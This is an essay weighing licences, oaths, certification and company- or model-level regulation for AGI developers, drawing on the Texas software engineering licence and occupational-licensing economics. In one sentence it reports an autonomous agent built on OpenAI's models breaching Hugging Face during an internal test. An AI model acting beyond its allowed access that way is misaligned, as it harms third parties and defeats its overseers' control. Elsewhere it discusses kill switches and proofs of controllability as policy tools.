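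Gil and Selman also wanted guidelines for professional certifications attesting to expertise in all aspects of AI, including ethics. They expected certifications to matter most for jobs with high-stakes decisions and for organisations without AI expertise. A hospital hiring its first AI engineer may need a certifying body to assess the applicant. Frontier developers have high-stakes jobs too, but they can judge technical skill better than almost any examiner, so certification would be useful there mainly for its safety and ethics content. Gil and Selman were also trying to relieve a severe shortage of AI experts, and they did not suggest requiring certification before someone starts work.

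The mathematician Hannah Fry made a similar complaint about teaching in a 2019 Guardian interview, where she called for a Hippocratic oath for mathematicians and data scientists. She said medical students learn about ethics from the first day, while in mathematics it is "a bolt-on at best".

*A Hippocratic Oath for data science*, published in The Conversation, replied that degree programs have limited time and that statistical literacy is the more pressing need. Some sentencing algorithms recommended jail disproportionately for poor and minority defendants because the data reflected past prejudice. Their designers may have meant well, and better training in recognizing biased samples might have led them to question the results. This objection applies to all of Baum's methods. Persuasion can get engineers to use safety methods they already know, but it does much less when they want to make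 a system safe and don't know how, which is partly the situation with AGI.

Comparisons with the Hippocratic oath have a further weakness, because mathematicians, unlike doctors, usually never meet the people their work affects. *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians?* (2021) makes this point and recommends that professional societies sponsor an international code of ethics and syllabuses for mathematics degrees. On this view, engineering and accountancy are better models than medicine.

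### What the oaths would have people promise

Rittberg (2022), in *Hippocratic Oaths for Mathematicians?*, interprets Fry as asking for an oath to engage with the ethical side of one's work, not for any particular wording. Others have proposed specific wording, including Dana Suskind (2025), a surgeon at the University of Chicago, who proposed a "Hinton Oath" in the TIME article *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* after watching her son's white coat ceremony at medical school. She named the oath after Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who has warned that AI could escape human control, but she wrote its nine promises herself and offered them as a starting point for people who know the field better.

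The Oxford Oath comes from the Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI), a group of theologians. Lyndon Drake, a college chaplain who works on the project, writes in *Why does the world need an AI Oath?* (2026) that people in the industry had approached Oxford's theology faculty for ethical guidance. He says the idea of an oath had also come from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The draft in OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* has a religious form, sworn in the presence of God, and a secular one, sworn in the light of truth and conscience.

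| Subject | Hinton Oath (Suskind) | Oxford Oath (OCTAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Not to create tools that people cannot oversee, control or reverse | To make one's work governable and a help to human judgement |
| Honesty | Not to build systems designed to deceive or manipulate; to disclose data sources | To put "appropriate truthfulness" into the work and describe it honestly |
| Possible harm | To ask before deployment who benefits and who bears the risks | To build with restraint, and with both optimism and caution |
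| Human abilities | To strengthen people's capabilities and judgement | To enhance creativity and support dignified work |

Suskind's promise about control matters most for AGI, and it is strict. Taken literally, it forbids publishing the weights of a powerful model, because nobody can recall the copies others have downloaded. It might even forbid building AGI for now, since nobody has shown how to control a system more capable than its makers. An engineer who made the promise sincerely might have to resign from a frontier developer. The Oxford promise is much easier to keep, but two signers who disagreed about releasing a model could both believe they were keeping it.

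The Oxford text also makes only a soft promise about conflicts with employers. Signers of the accompanying open letter say that when conscience and profession conflict, they "will exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience", and they acknowledge that people vary widely in their power to speak out. Bill Joy's oath, by contrast, would have had scientists blow the whistle at serious personal sacrifice. Drake explains that most people who work on AI are not leaders and have limited agency. That is a humane reason for a soft promise, but the promise would give little guidance to the developer whom Strümke and colleagues describe, with a discriminatory hiring tool and an unsympathetic manager.

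The oath is not yet final. OCTAI opened its *Oxford Open Letter on AI* for signature first, and the letter has 97 confirmed signatories. In June 2026, Drake said that the group would reflect for some months before forming a fellowship of people who had sworn the oath, because an oath should last a very long time.

### Promises without penalties

One objection to an oath is that it binds only the willing. People who would cut corners can refuse to swear it or simply break it, and nobody can stop them from working. *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* (D'Agostino, 2022) collects opinions on the question for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. John Nosta, a health technology adviser, called an oath more of a "feel good" tactic than a practical solution, and pointed out that people control fire with legislation and insurance. Daniel Roy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto,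 thought the analogy with medicine too poor to guide AI research. Medicine's own record also gives reason for doubt. D'Agostino recalls the experiments of Nazi doctors and the American study at Tuskegee that left black men with syphilis untreated. Doctors today answer to the law whether or not they swore an oath, and Rittberg notes that medical students in Germany do not swear one.

Supporters have a reasonable reply. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist at Boston University, told D’Agostino that oaths formalise a community's standards and expectations, which is useful in a field without licences. Nikolaos Siafakas of the University of Crete wants a single universal oath because it would make scientists' values more uniform. He is also one of the few advocates of an oath to write about AGI. In *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?*, he argues that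 the dangers may grow when AI reaches human level and that scientists' personal responsibility could help to keep its use constructive. Drake answered the objection directly in an interview with El País, partly translated in *Oxford University Theologians Featured in EL PAÍS* by Oxford's Faculty of Theology and Religion. He said that an oath creates an ethos and that signatories can question one another when their actions contradict it. He added that society also needs laws.

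Whether it is enough for engineers to question one another depends on how many other people could do the work. In the invented example about refusing unsafe work, refusal was barely worthwhile when the company could ask ten other engineers, each of whom would accept with probability 0.2. If an oath and some peer pressure halve that probability to 0.1, the chance that the company finds a replacement falls from 0.89 to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65, and refusing is clearly worthwhile even without a board or penalty. For AGI, voluntary commitment looks most promising in the few frontier jobs that require rare skills, because there are fewer possible replacements and they often know one another. It would fail for jobs that thousands of engineers could do, and peers can't question work that a company keeps secret from them.

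Biotechnology offers a practical comparison. Several people whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed praised a consortium of companies that make DNA to order and have agreed, largely voluntarily, on safeguards against selling dangerous sequences. One of its founders had to "stare down" people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who then released it. The members also have a selfish motive, since supplying a lethal virus would ruin a company. But the consortium covers only about 80% of orders, and a customer who wants a dangerous sequence can order from a company outside it.

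## The case for regulating companies and models instead of individuals

The members of the DNA consortium are companies. If it had signed up individual technicians instead, a firm that wanted to fill a dangerous order could have given the job to someone who hadn't signed. Some writers apply the same reasoning to AI development. Because the company decides what to build, how fast to build it and when to release it, they would place the duties on the company and its models. Legislators have so far mostly agreed.

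### Who makes the decisions

Mittelstadt recommended licensing the developers of high-risk systems, but his next recommendation was to move from professional ethics, which covers how individual practitioners behave, to organisational ethics, which covers the aims and conduct of the businesses that employ them. He observed that most AI ethics initiatives resemble professional codes, because they address developers' values and leave the business interests behind a product largely unquestioned. He thought this was convenient for companies, because people then argue about unethical individuals instead of unethical organisations and business models.

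Commercial incentives explain much of the problem. Managers press developers to put the company's interests first, and the company and its employees owe their main legal duties to shareholders. Careful methods also cost money, since somebody has to consult the people a system will affect or pay an ethicist to work with the team. Mittelstadt expects companies to drop such work when it conflicts with commercial incentives. Training might make an engineer want to do the work, but it won't fund it. At a frontier developer, executives also set the size of the safety team, which a licensed pretraining engineer can't control.

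Harm can also come from many small decisions, none of which looks very bad alone. Suppose, for illustration, that ten teams each run an independent check on a new model and that each check catches 30% of dangerous faults. A fault gets past all ten with probability 0.7^10, or about 0.028. Then management brings the launch forward and five teams skip their checks, which raises the probability to 0.7^5, or about 0.168. A tribunal that judged each engineer separately would find that each omission raised the risk only from 0.028 to 0.040, which is hardly enough to justify ending a career. More than half of the extra risk exists only because the five omissions coincided, and management caused all five by moving the date. Sharma's licensed signatory, who answers for the whole system, would formally close this gap, but would be held responsible for the effects of a deadline that someone else set.

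Companies can also pay much larger penalties than people can. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Homeland Security Department order a developer to slow or shut down a powerful system. A company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, an amount the maximum fine would reach in 25 days.

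### Rules on the model itself

A regulator could go further and largely ignore who built a system if the system passes a safety review. The most thorough proposal of this kind for AGI is *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The requirements would depend on how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with one of them would need a safety audit before deployment. For a system with two, the developer would have to register before training and then persuade national authorities that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level.

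A system with all three counts as AGI. A government would have to approve the safety plan before training began, and the developer would have to supply a mathematical proof that people could control the finished system, including through a kill switch that nobody could remove. The scheme would prohibit any model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP until countries agreed to lift the cap. It sets no conditions on who may work for the developer.

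Regulating models works better than licensing developers when nobody knows how to control an AGI. A licensing board would presumably go on licensing people who passed its examination, whereas a regulator could withhold permission for a model until someone found out how to control it. This seems to me the best argument for regulating models, and it gets stronger as the systems become less well understood.

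The drawback is that the rule for AGI may amount to a ban, since nobody appears to have produced such a proof for a frontier model. The institute might accept that, because it thinks narrower tools could deliver almost all the benefits. A government that wanted AGI anyway would have to settle for weaker evidence, such as test results, and would then depend on the judgement of the people who ran the tests. The institute compares its standards to those for American nuclear plants. Owners of those plants must show that the annual risk of a meltdown is below one in a million, but the United States also licenses the people who operate the reactors.

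### How licensing compares with the alternatives

Hadley rated nine policies for responsible AI on three criteria: the barriers to widespread adoption, how likely organisations were to adopt the policy without a mandate, and its potential impact. She did not combine the ratings into an overall ranking.

| Policy | Barriers | Voluntary use | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing or certifying developers | High | Low | Medium |
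| AI ethics statements | Low | High | Low |
| Audits or assessments before deployment | High | Medium | High |
| Accountability after deployment | High | Low | High |
| Databases of AI systems or incidents | Low | Low | Low |
| Involving affected communities | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Support for responsible AI education | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Support for responsible AI research | Medium | High | Medium |
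| Support for diversity in AI development | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Licensing did badly, as six of the other eight policies, including education, did at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The exceptions were ethics statements and databases, which Hadley expected to achieve little. The two policies with the highest expected impact, audits and accountability, apply mainly to organisations.

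She also recommended who should pursue each policy, rating licensing or certification a high priority for professional societies and a low one for companies. She advised Congress and the states not to invest in it, although a compulsory licence would need a federal or state statute. She worried that the states would create a patchwork of different certifications for a technology that crosses borders.

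These ratings are one researcher's judgement after reading the literature, and two of them matter less for AGI. Low voluntary uptake is not an argument against a legal requirement. The barriers are high partly because nobody has defined the profession, but a definition matters less if the rule covers only named roles at frontier developers. Hadley also thought licensing would probably need a narrow mandate like this. Her doubt about impact is more relevant to AGI, because it rests on her belief that individual action alone can't make AI development responsible.

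The people closest to AGI development have shown little interest in qualifications. In spring 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI sent 92 experts a list of 50 practices that AGI labs might adopt, and 51 replied, about half of them from the labs. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* reports that an average of 85% agreed with each practice, and that every practice had majority support except notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model.

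None of the 50 practices concerns the training or qualifications of staff. The closest is background checks on directors, senior executives and key employees. Of the 38 people who answered that question, 82% supported the checks. They may turn up a fraud conviction, but they won't show whether someone can design a sound evaluation. Another practice, which 84% supported, is to require at least two people to make critical decisions such as changing the training data. This limits the damage one careless employee can do, but it doesn't test anyone's knowledge.

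Respondents then suggested 50 further practices. One wanted labs to educate employees and investors about the risks of advanced AI, another wanted new staff and managers to be taught how a responsible AGI developer would behave, and a third wanted independent directors with technical expertise in AI safety. Nobody suggested an examination or licence for engineers. The researchers had compiled their own list from labs' existing and planned practices, published proposals and talks with colleagues, so the omission suggests that licensing was hardly on the agenda in 2023. It doesn't mean that the experts had considered and rejected the idea.

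### What the laws ask of the people who do the work

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that companies should write, follow and publish safety frameworks, which explain how they identify and manage severe risks. OpenAI once advocated a stronger measure, licensing powerful frontier models, but this would not have required individual engineers to hold licences either.

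California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish such a framework and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide for AI companies, also mentions a narrower Connecticut law on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks. None of these laws appears to require anyone to hold a qualification. SB 53 does single out employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, but it does so to protect them when they report a danger.

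The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise that the teams testing for severe risks will combine technical skill with knowledge of the relevant field. Examples of suitable evidence include a doctorate, having designed a widely used evaluation, or three years of relevant professional experience. The code also calls for background checks on people who could get access to unreleased model weights. As in Yampolskiy and Fox's scheme, the qualifications apply to the people who check the system, not to those who build it.

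*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least. It would require companies training frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Under the July 2026 version, a Commerce official would license those organisations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), so the licence would apply to auditors rather than developers. The revised version would set no binding federal safety standards.

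Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before any use, even internal. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

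One clause in the SAFE AI Act doesn't mention individuals' qualifications but could plausibly support a rule about them. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, could require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" over AI development. An official deciding whether oversight was meaningful would eventually have to ask what the overseers understood.

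Laws on companies can have the same gap as Sharma's licence, which would exempt research. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent was part of an internal test and used an unreleased model. The bill probably wouldn't have covered this breach, because it applies only to systems that a company offers to others and only to incidents outside structured testing. The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem by covering internal use.

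### Making the company prove that its staff are competent

As a middle course, the law could regulate the company and require it to employ competent people. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for organisations that develop or use AI, already works this way. Clause 7.2 requires an organisation to determine what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance, and to ensure that they have it through education, training or experience. The organisation must also act to fill any gaps, check whether the action worked, and keep documents as evidence. An outside body can audit this and certify the organisation's management system, but no employee receives a credential.

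U.S. law imposes a similar rule on drug manufacturers. Everyone who makes or packs a drug must have the education, training and experience to do their assigned job, and the manufacturer is responsible for ensuring that they do. Few of these workers need a personal licence.

Regulating AGI companies instead of individual developers avoids the need to define a profession, because the duty is tied to the work people do. It can cover security engineers and the executives who approve releases as easily as the pretraining team, and a company can revise its requirements in weeks when methods change. It also suits AGI development because the field has no agreed examination.

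The weakness is that the company sets its own standard of competence. A frontier developer could decide that two years on the pretraining team make someone competent in safety, file the paperwork and pass the audit. ISO/IEC 42001 is also voluntary and is meant for organisations of every kind, including ones that only use AI. A law for frontier developers would therefore have to name the covered roles and set a minimum level of competence for each, as the European code begins to do for evaluation teams.

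Regulating companies and models would also require competent auditors. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so demand for them will soon rise. Hadley noted a concern that auditors may lack the technical expertise for the job, and suggested that certifying or licensing them could help to standardise it. Auditors are a small group with a fairly clear task, and regulators will give weight to their signatures. They are therefore better candidates for personal licences than engineers, if anyone in frontier AI needs one soon.

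### What company rules leave out

Supporters of licensing can reply that none of this helps an employee whose manager orders them to do something unsafe. Under a competence rule, the developer in the hiring-tool example would understand what was wrong with the tool, but could still lose the job for refusing to finish it and would have no professional duty to cite.

Whistleblower laws help by protecting people who report dangers, but the work may continue during an investigation, and legal protection doesn't always prevent retaliation. In 2019, Mittelstadt expected that people who put the public before their employer would often suffer serious personal consequences.

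Government evaluators inside the company might do more than a licensing board. Under the SAFE AI Act, an engineer who thought a test was inadequate could raise it with an official in the same building, whose department could block the release. If a manager replaced that engineer with someone willing to approve the test, a licensing board could punish the replacement months later, but it could not stop the release.

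## The case against licensing, and the record in software engineering

Opponents of licensing can also cite a precedent in software engineering. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, but few people wanted the licence, and the national examination that followed ended because too few people took it.

### What critics expect from an AI licence

Much of the criticism dates from 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, replied that licences are inherently anti-competitive. He also thought Altman's proposal insufficient because it would reach only the biggest developers. Most of Altman's critics, like Altman himself, had the licensing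 of companies in mind, and some of their arguments are weaker against a licence for engineers.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that governments could not enforce a licence. Malicious developers would ignore it, so the authorities would have to monitor data centres for large training jobs, which gets harder as training gets cheaper. The compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, was trained on fewer than 400 chips in two months, at a cost Kapoor and Narayanan put at under $1 million. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most.

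They also expected licensing to leave fewer companies in the industry. If thousands of apps run on one company's model, a security flaw in it exposes all of them, and a job applicant the model rejects once may be rejected everywhere. They preferred to have academics, companies and non-profits all building and testing the strongest models, because outsiders find faults that insiders miss.

These two complaints are in tension, since a licence that nobody can enforce won't do much to concentrate an industry. Both could still be partly true if universities and small companies obeyed the rule while reckless developers ignored it. Falling costs are less of a problem for a rule aimed at frontier developers, because legislators can raise the threshold as the frontier moves. But as costs fall, unlicensed people may be able to build a model that was dangerous enough to need licensed staff a few years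 earlier.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), an article in the George Washington Law Review, describes practical difficulties with licensing AI models. A car regulator can design a crash test that imitates real accidents, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use to test. Developers also update their models often, so the regulator would have to decide which updates need a new licence. A threshold based on computing power would miss small models that perform as well as larger ones, and one based on the number of users would have missed OpenAI, which was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.

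A personal licence avoids most of these problems, because an engineer's licence remains valid when the model changes. The article's objections about competition and openness are harder to answer. Compliance costs take up a larger share of revenue at a small company than at a large one. Volunteers on an open-source project have no employer to pay for their courses, fees and insurance. Sharma's exemption for open-source communities would spare them these costs.

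Another objection is political. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* asks whether a regulator would license GIPPR, a chatbot from the conservative search engine TUSK. A board that licensed individual engineers could raise the same problem, particularly if it judged their ethics as well as their competence. Some of these judgements have no neutral answer, as in Sharma's own example of COMPAS, where no design could be fair in both of two reasonable senses. A board would have much less room to punish opinions if the licence covered only safety duties, such as protecting model weights and reporting dangerous test results.

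Few critics have addressed the licensing of individual AI engineers. One is the security expert Bruce Schneier, whose *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) responds to Sharma's article. He wrote that he could see the appeal of licensing, but that it had never seemed feasible to him and might not be feasible now. He placed the idea in a decades-long debate about licensing software engineers.

### How Texas came to license software engineers

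In 1993 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Computer Society of the IEEE, an engineering institute, began working together to develop software engineering as a profession. They started projects on a code of ethics, a curriculum and a body of knowledge (the agreed list of what a competent practitioner must know). In 1998 they set up a permanent committee to continue the work.

Texas had licensed engineers since 1937. According to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, the state created the board after a school explosion in New London killed nearly 300 students and teachers. The law allowed only licensed people to practice engineering. But in 1965, mainly at the request of industry, the legislature exempted employees of private companies. This exemption affected what followed more than anything the computing societies did.

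In June 1998 the board recognised software engineering as a discipline. Engineers who wrote software had previously obtained licences in other disciplines, such as electrical engineering. John Speed, who had been the board's executive director, explains the reasoning in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (1999). So many people called themselves software engineers that the legal restrictions on the word "engineer" threatened to become a hardship for business, and the board wanted to make it easier for these people to get licences.

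No examination in software engineering existed, so an applicant for a software engineering licence needed a suitable degree, 16 years of experience (12 with an accredited engineering degree) and nine references, five of them from licensed engineers. By May 2002 Texas had issued 44 of these licences.

The licence also covered only some kinds of software. In Speed's account, Texas law treated software for power systems, mechanical devices and other engineered equipment as engineering, but not most financial or business software. People could write the excluded software without a licence, as long as they didn't call the work software engineering. The definition probably wouldn't have covered language models either.

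### Why ACM refused to help

The Texas board asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help define what its examination should test. ACM set up an advisory panel in March 1999, but in May its council voted to oppose licensing as premature and unlikely to improve software. ACM then stopped taking part in the Texas work. It stayed on its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society until June 2000, when it left because it thought the committee was focusing too much on licensing. Some accounts mistakenly date both withdrawals to 1999.

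Communications of the ACM's *Not Now, Not Like This* reports that when the panel asked the Texas officials why they wanted to license software engineers, they answered, "To assure the public safety." The panel agreed that no licence could do that, because nobody knew how to test whether a person would write safe programs, and software had nothing like a building code. The council feared that ACM's help would falsely reassure the public. Several members also suspected that engineering bodies wanted licence fees from a growing field as fewer people entered the traditional ones.

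The panel was not unanimous. Some members thought licensing was inevitable and that ACM should help do it well. Others hoped that introducing licensing would make the field mature, which is essentially Sharma's argument from the history of medicine.

John White, ACM's chief executive, and Barbara Simons, a former president, later restated the council's position in an article for ACM (2002). They wrote that people would take a licence as an authoritative statement that its holder could produce reliable software, and that the state of knowledge was too immature to support such a statement. They did not object to software engineering being a profession, and said a field doesn't need licensing to be one.

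The worry about false assurance is stronger for AGI. A licensee's signature on a frontier model might persuade a minister or an investor that someone had established that the model was safe, when the signatory had only checked that the staff had run the usual tests. A licensing law could reduce this danger by stating exactly what the signature certifies, though the public might not read it that carefully.

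ACM also appointed a task force on safety-critical software, meaning software whose failure can kill people. Its chairs, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, reported in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the task force unanimously concluded that licensing under the existing system for professional engineers would be neither practical nor effective. The first examination covered subjects such as thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, and examiners typically took three years to update a test. The most important objection was that nearly everyone who wrote safety-critical software worked for a company or the government and would be exempt from licensing.

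Knight and Leveson also disputed the view, now held by Sharma, that malpractice lawsuits and insurance would make engineers more careful. They pointed out that lawyers, insurers, judges and jurors would help decide what counts as good engineering, and that insurers would reward whatever reduced the risk of losing a case. An engineer might then have to choose between the safest practice and the one that was easiest to defend in court. This is a risk for frontier AI, where the best safety methods change quickly and an insurer would probably prefer an older checklist.

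### The examination and its 81 candidates

The IEEE Computer Society carried on without ACM. In the early 2000s it began offering a voluntary certification for software developers, with an exam based on its guide to the body of knowledge, and in the mid-2010s it replaced that certification with several similar ones. The guide had critics from the start. Cem Kaner, a lawyer and software testing expert who had been a member of the ACM task force, argued in *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"* that the guide's promoters were using it as a basis for licensing. He encouraged a public record of protest, even though he expected protest to have little influence on them.

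Texas stopped licensing software engineers on experience alone in 2006. Candidates then had to take an examination in another branch of engineering until April 2013, when a software examination became available nationally. This is why some sources date the Texas licence to 1998 and others to 2013. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), two IEEE bodies and the Texas board developed the software examination together, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). They had been campaigning for software licensing since 2007.

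By early 2018 the software engineering examination had run five times, with a total of 81 candidates. In April 2017 only 15 people took it for the first time, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 55 for naval architecture. NCEES, the national council that runs the engineering examinations, reviews any that attract fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. In February 2018 its directors decided to end the software examination after April 2019. The often-quoted total of 81 leaves out the last two sittings, but the full total can't be much higher, since only 19 people had registered for the first of them.

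### Why so few people wanted the licence

Requiring candidates to pass the general engineering test first must have discouraged some people. IEEE-USA, the institute's American arm, noted that many competent software engineers had backgrounds that did not prepare them for it. But Britain had no such requirement and got a similar result. A software developer there could become a Chartered Engineer, a voluntary title, through education, training, experience and a technical interview. In a sidebar to Speed's article, the consultant Trevor Burridge observed that only a small minority of developers applied for any form of professional membership. Employers didn't ask for it, so developers saw no reason to get it, and since few had it, employers had little reason to ask.

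Knight and Leveson's figures for other kinds of engineer suggest that the exemption helps explain low licensing rates. In 2001 about 40% of American civil engineers were licensed, compared with about 10% of electrical engineers. Electrical engineering has a settled science and its own examination, so a lack of agreed knowledge can't account for the difference. Civil engineers often submit designs to state agencies, which require a licensed engineer's signature. Most electrical engineers work on their employers' products, where nobody asks for a licence.

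Enforcement was weak as well. Tim Miller, who ran the examinations for NCEES, told NSPE that it was hard to attract candidates if the state boards weren't regulating the profession. Speed had reported 19 years earlier that people who needed a licence in Texas often tried to avoid the law by calling their work "technical consulting". A company could similarly rename its staff to avoid a rule that applied to "AI engineers", which is a reason to define covered roles by the work rather than the title.

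Exemption seems the best of these explanations, since it also accounts for the lack of demand from employers. Most software engineers were never required to hold a licence, so the software record is poor evidence on whether a compulsory one would make AI safer. It is much better evidence against voluntary certification. Without a law or a large employer behind it, a credential for AGI developers would probably attract as little demand as the software ones did.

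Opponents can draw a harsher lesson from Texas, where the legislature passed a strict law after a disaster and industry persuaded it 28 years later to exempt most of the people the law covered. Frontier AI companies are richer than the Texas manufacturers of 1965, and they could ask for an exemption before any licences are issued.

### What licences do to jobs, prices and quality

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, give perhaps the most useful estimates of the costs of licensing. States license different jobs; Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin doesn't. Kleiner and Soltas used these differences to compare pay, hours and employment in the same occupation across states, adjusting for general differences between the states. Their data came from a large government survey that has asked about licences since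 2015.

Moving an occupation from wholly unlicensed to wholly licensed raised wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3% but cut employment by 29%, so total hours worked fell by about 27%. Consumers valued the service more, which made up for 80% of the price increase. Workers' higher pay covered only about 60% of the cost of their required training. Overall, licensing caused a loss of about 12% of the occupation's surplus, which is the total value that workers and customers get from trading with each other.

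The comparison works only if states' choices about which occupations to license are more or less arbitrary, but states may license an occupation for reasons that also affect its wages. Still, other estimates also suggest that licences keep people out. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Does Occupational Licensing Affect US Consumers and Workers?* (2020), a think-tank brief, cites one study that found roughly one missing worker for every five in a licensed occupation. Another found that licensing slowed an occupation's growth by a fifth, so an occupation that would have grown by 12% in a decade grew by 10%.

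The effects are much smaller for engineers. In *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market*, Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2018) compared licensing rules with census survey data and found little influence on wages or hours, often not statistically significant. They thought regulation of engineers was too diffuse to matter. Small effects are to be expected if most engineers are exempt, so supporters can't use this result to show that a strict licence for AI developers would have little economic cost.

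The evidence that licensing improves quality is mixed. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* cites studies in which licensing improved previously unregulated health care, including one on early midwifery laws and deaths in childbirth. It also cites research suggesting that stricter requirements bring diminishing returns, such as work on a rule that lengthened accountants' education. A modest minimum standard may therefore provide most of the benefit, while stricter requirements mainly keep people out. The article also notes that licensing in medicine, cosmetology and plumbing, combined with racist admissions to unions and professional schools, sharply reduced the number of black Americans in those fields.

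Kleiner and Soltas also found that licensing looked better in occupations that more states license. Extrapolating from this trend, they estimated that a licence would raise what customers will pay by 50% in occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, and by nothing on average in occupations that no state licenses. No state currently licenses AI developers, so this estimate supports the opponents of licensing. But willingness to pay measures only a licence's value to customers. Kleiner and Soltas assume in their model that nobody else is harmed, and they acknowledge that this could miss a good reason for licensing, such as preventing badly built structures from injuring passers-by. Possible harm to outsiders is the main reason people propose licensing AGI developers.

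### Boards that regulate their competitors

Sharma relies on a North Carolina case that shows how a board of practitioners can act as a cartel. Practising dentists held six of the eight seats on the state's dental board. When people who weren't dentists began whitening teeth at lower prices, the board sent dozens of letters ordering them to stop. The Federal Trade Commission brought an antitrust case, and the board claimed the immunity that states have from antitrust law.

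The Supreme Court ruled against the board in 2015. It held that a state board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is immune from antitrust law only when the state actively supervises it. That supervision requires someone with no stake in the trade to review the substance of the board's decisions and have the power to veto or change them.

But the decision is about state boards, and Sharma (2025) proposes a federal one. Antitrust law generally doesn't reach federal agencies, so Congress would have to write the safeguards into the statute. Sharma's proposal to give non-practitioners an equal number of seats is one such safeguard, and a veto for another agency would be a stronger one.

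Private professional bodies do not have the state's immunity from antitrust law. NSPE's code of ethics once forbade engineers to bid against one another on price, and the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978, holding that the society could not defend it by arguing that competition itself was bad for safety. Three years later the Texas legislature authorised its own engineering board to restrict competitive bidding.

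The 1978 case could cause trouble for a voluntary profession of AGI developers. Suppose its code barred members from training models above a certain size until researchers had solved some safety problem. A company could call this an agreement among engineers to restrict output, and the profession might not be able to defend the restriction by arguing that it made people safer. A legislature that wanted engineers to have this power would do well to grant it explicitly.

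Licensing boards can also do harm when they aren't trying to exclude rivals. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, who wrote *The Licensing Racket*, argues in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025) that boards adapt slowly to new technology and so limit the public's access to useful services. A board for AGI developers would have to revise its standards far faster than the boards she criticises.

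### How much of this applies to frontier developers

Pasquale and Vaheesan argue in *The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 1)* that the campaign against licences undermines important social goals and distracts from worse problems in the labour market. Supporters of a licence for AGI developers can make a narrower argument, that the usual costs of licensing fall on people unlike frontier developers. A hairdresser may not be able to afford a year of compulsory training, but a company that spends billions of dollars on computing power can pay for its engineers' courses. Few small firms could enter the market even if no licence were required.

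An invented example shows how little the economic cost may matter. Suppose that frontier developers' work creates a surplus of $10 billion a year and that a licence destroys 12% of it, or $1.2 billion. If an AGI disaster would cost $100 trillion, the licence would pay for itself by reducing the annual chance of disaster by 0.0012 percentage points, or about one in 83,000. If it instead raised the chance by that much, the loss would double. A licence could raise the risk by keeping out a talented safety researcher who came from physics and lacked the right degree, or by occupying the best evaluators with paperwork. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether a licence would make AGI safer, which labour economics can't settle.

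A smaller workforce may not be a loss in AGI development. Kleiner and Soltas count lost employment as a loss because customers wanted the work done. Someone who thinks companies are developing AGI too fast might welcome fewer pretraining engineers, though not fewer people working on safety. An entry requirement would restrict both groups alike unless the licence were easier to get for safety roles, which would be odd because competence matters most in those roles.

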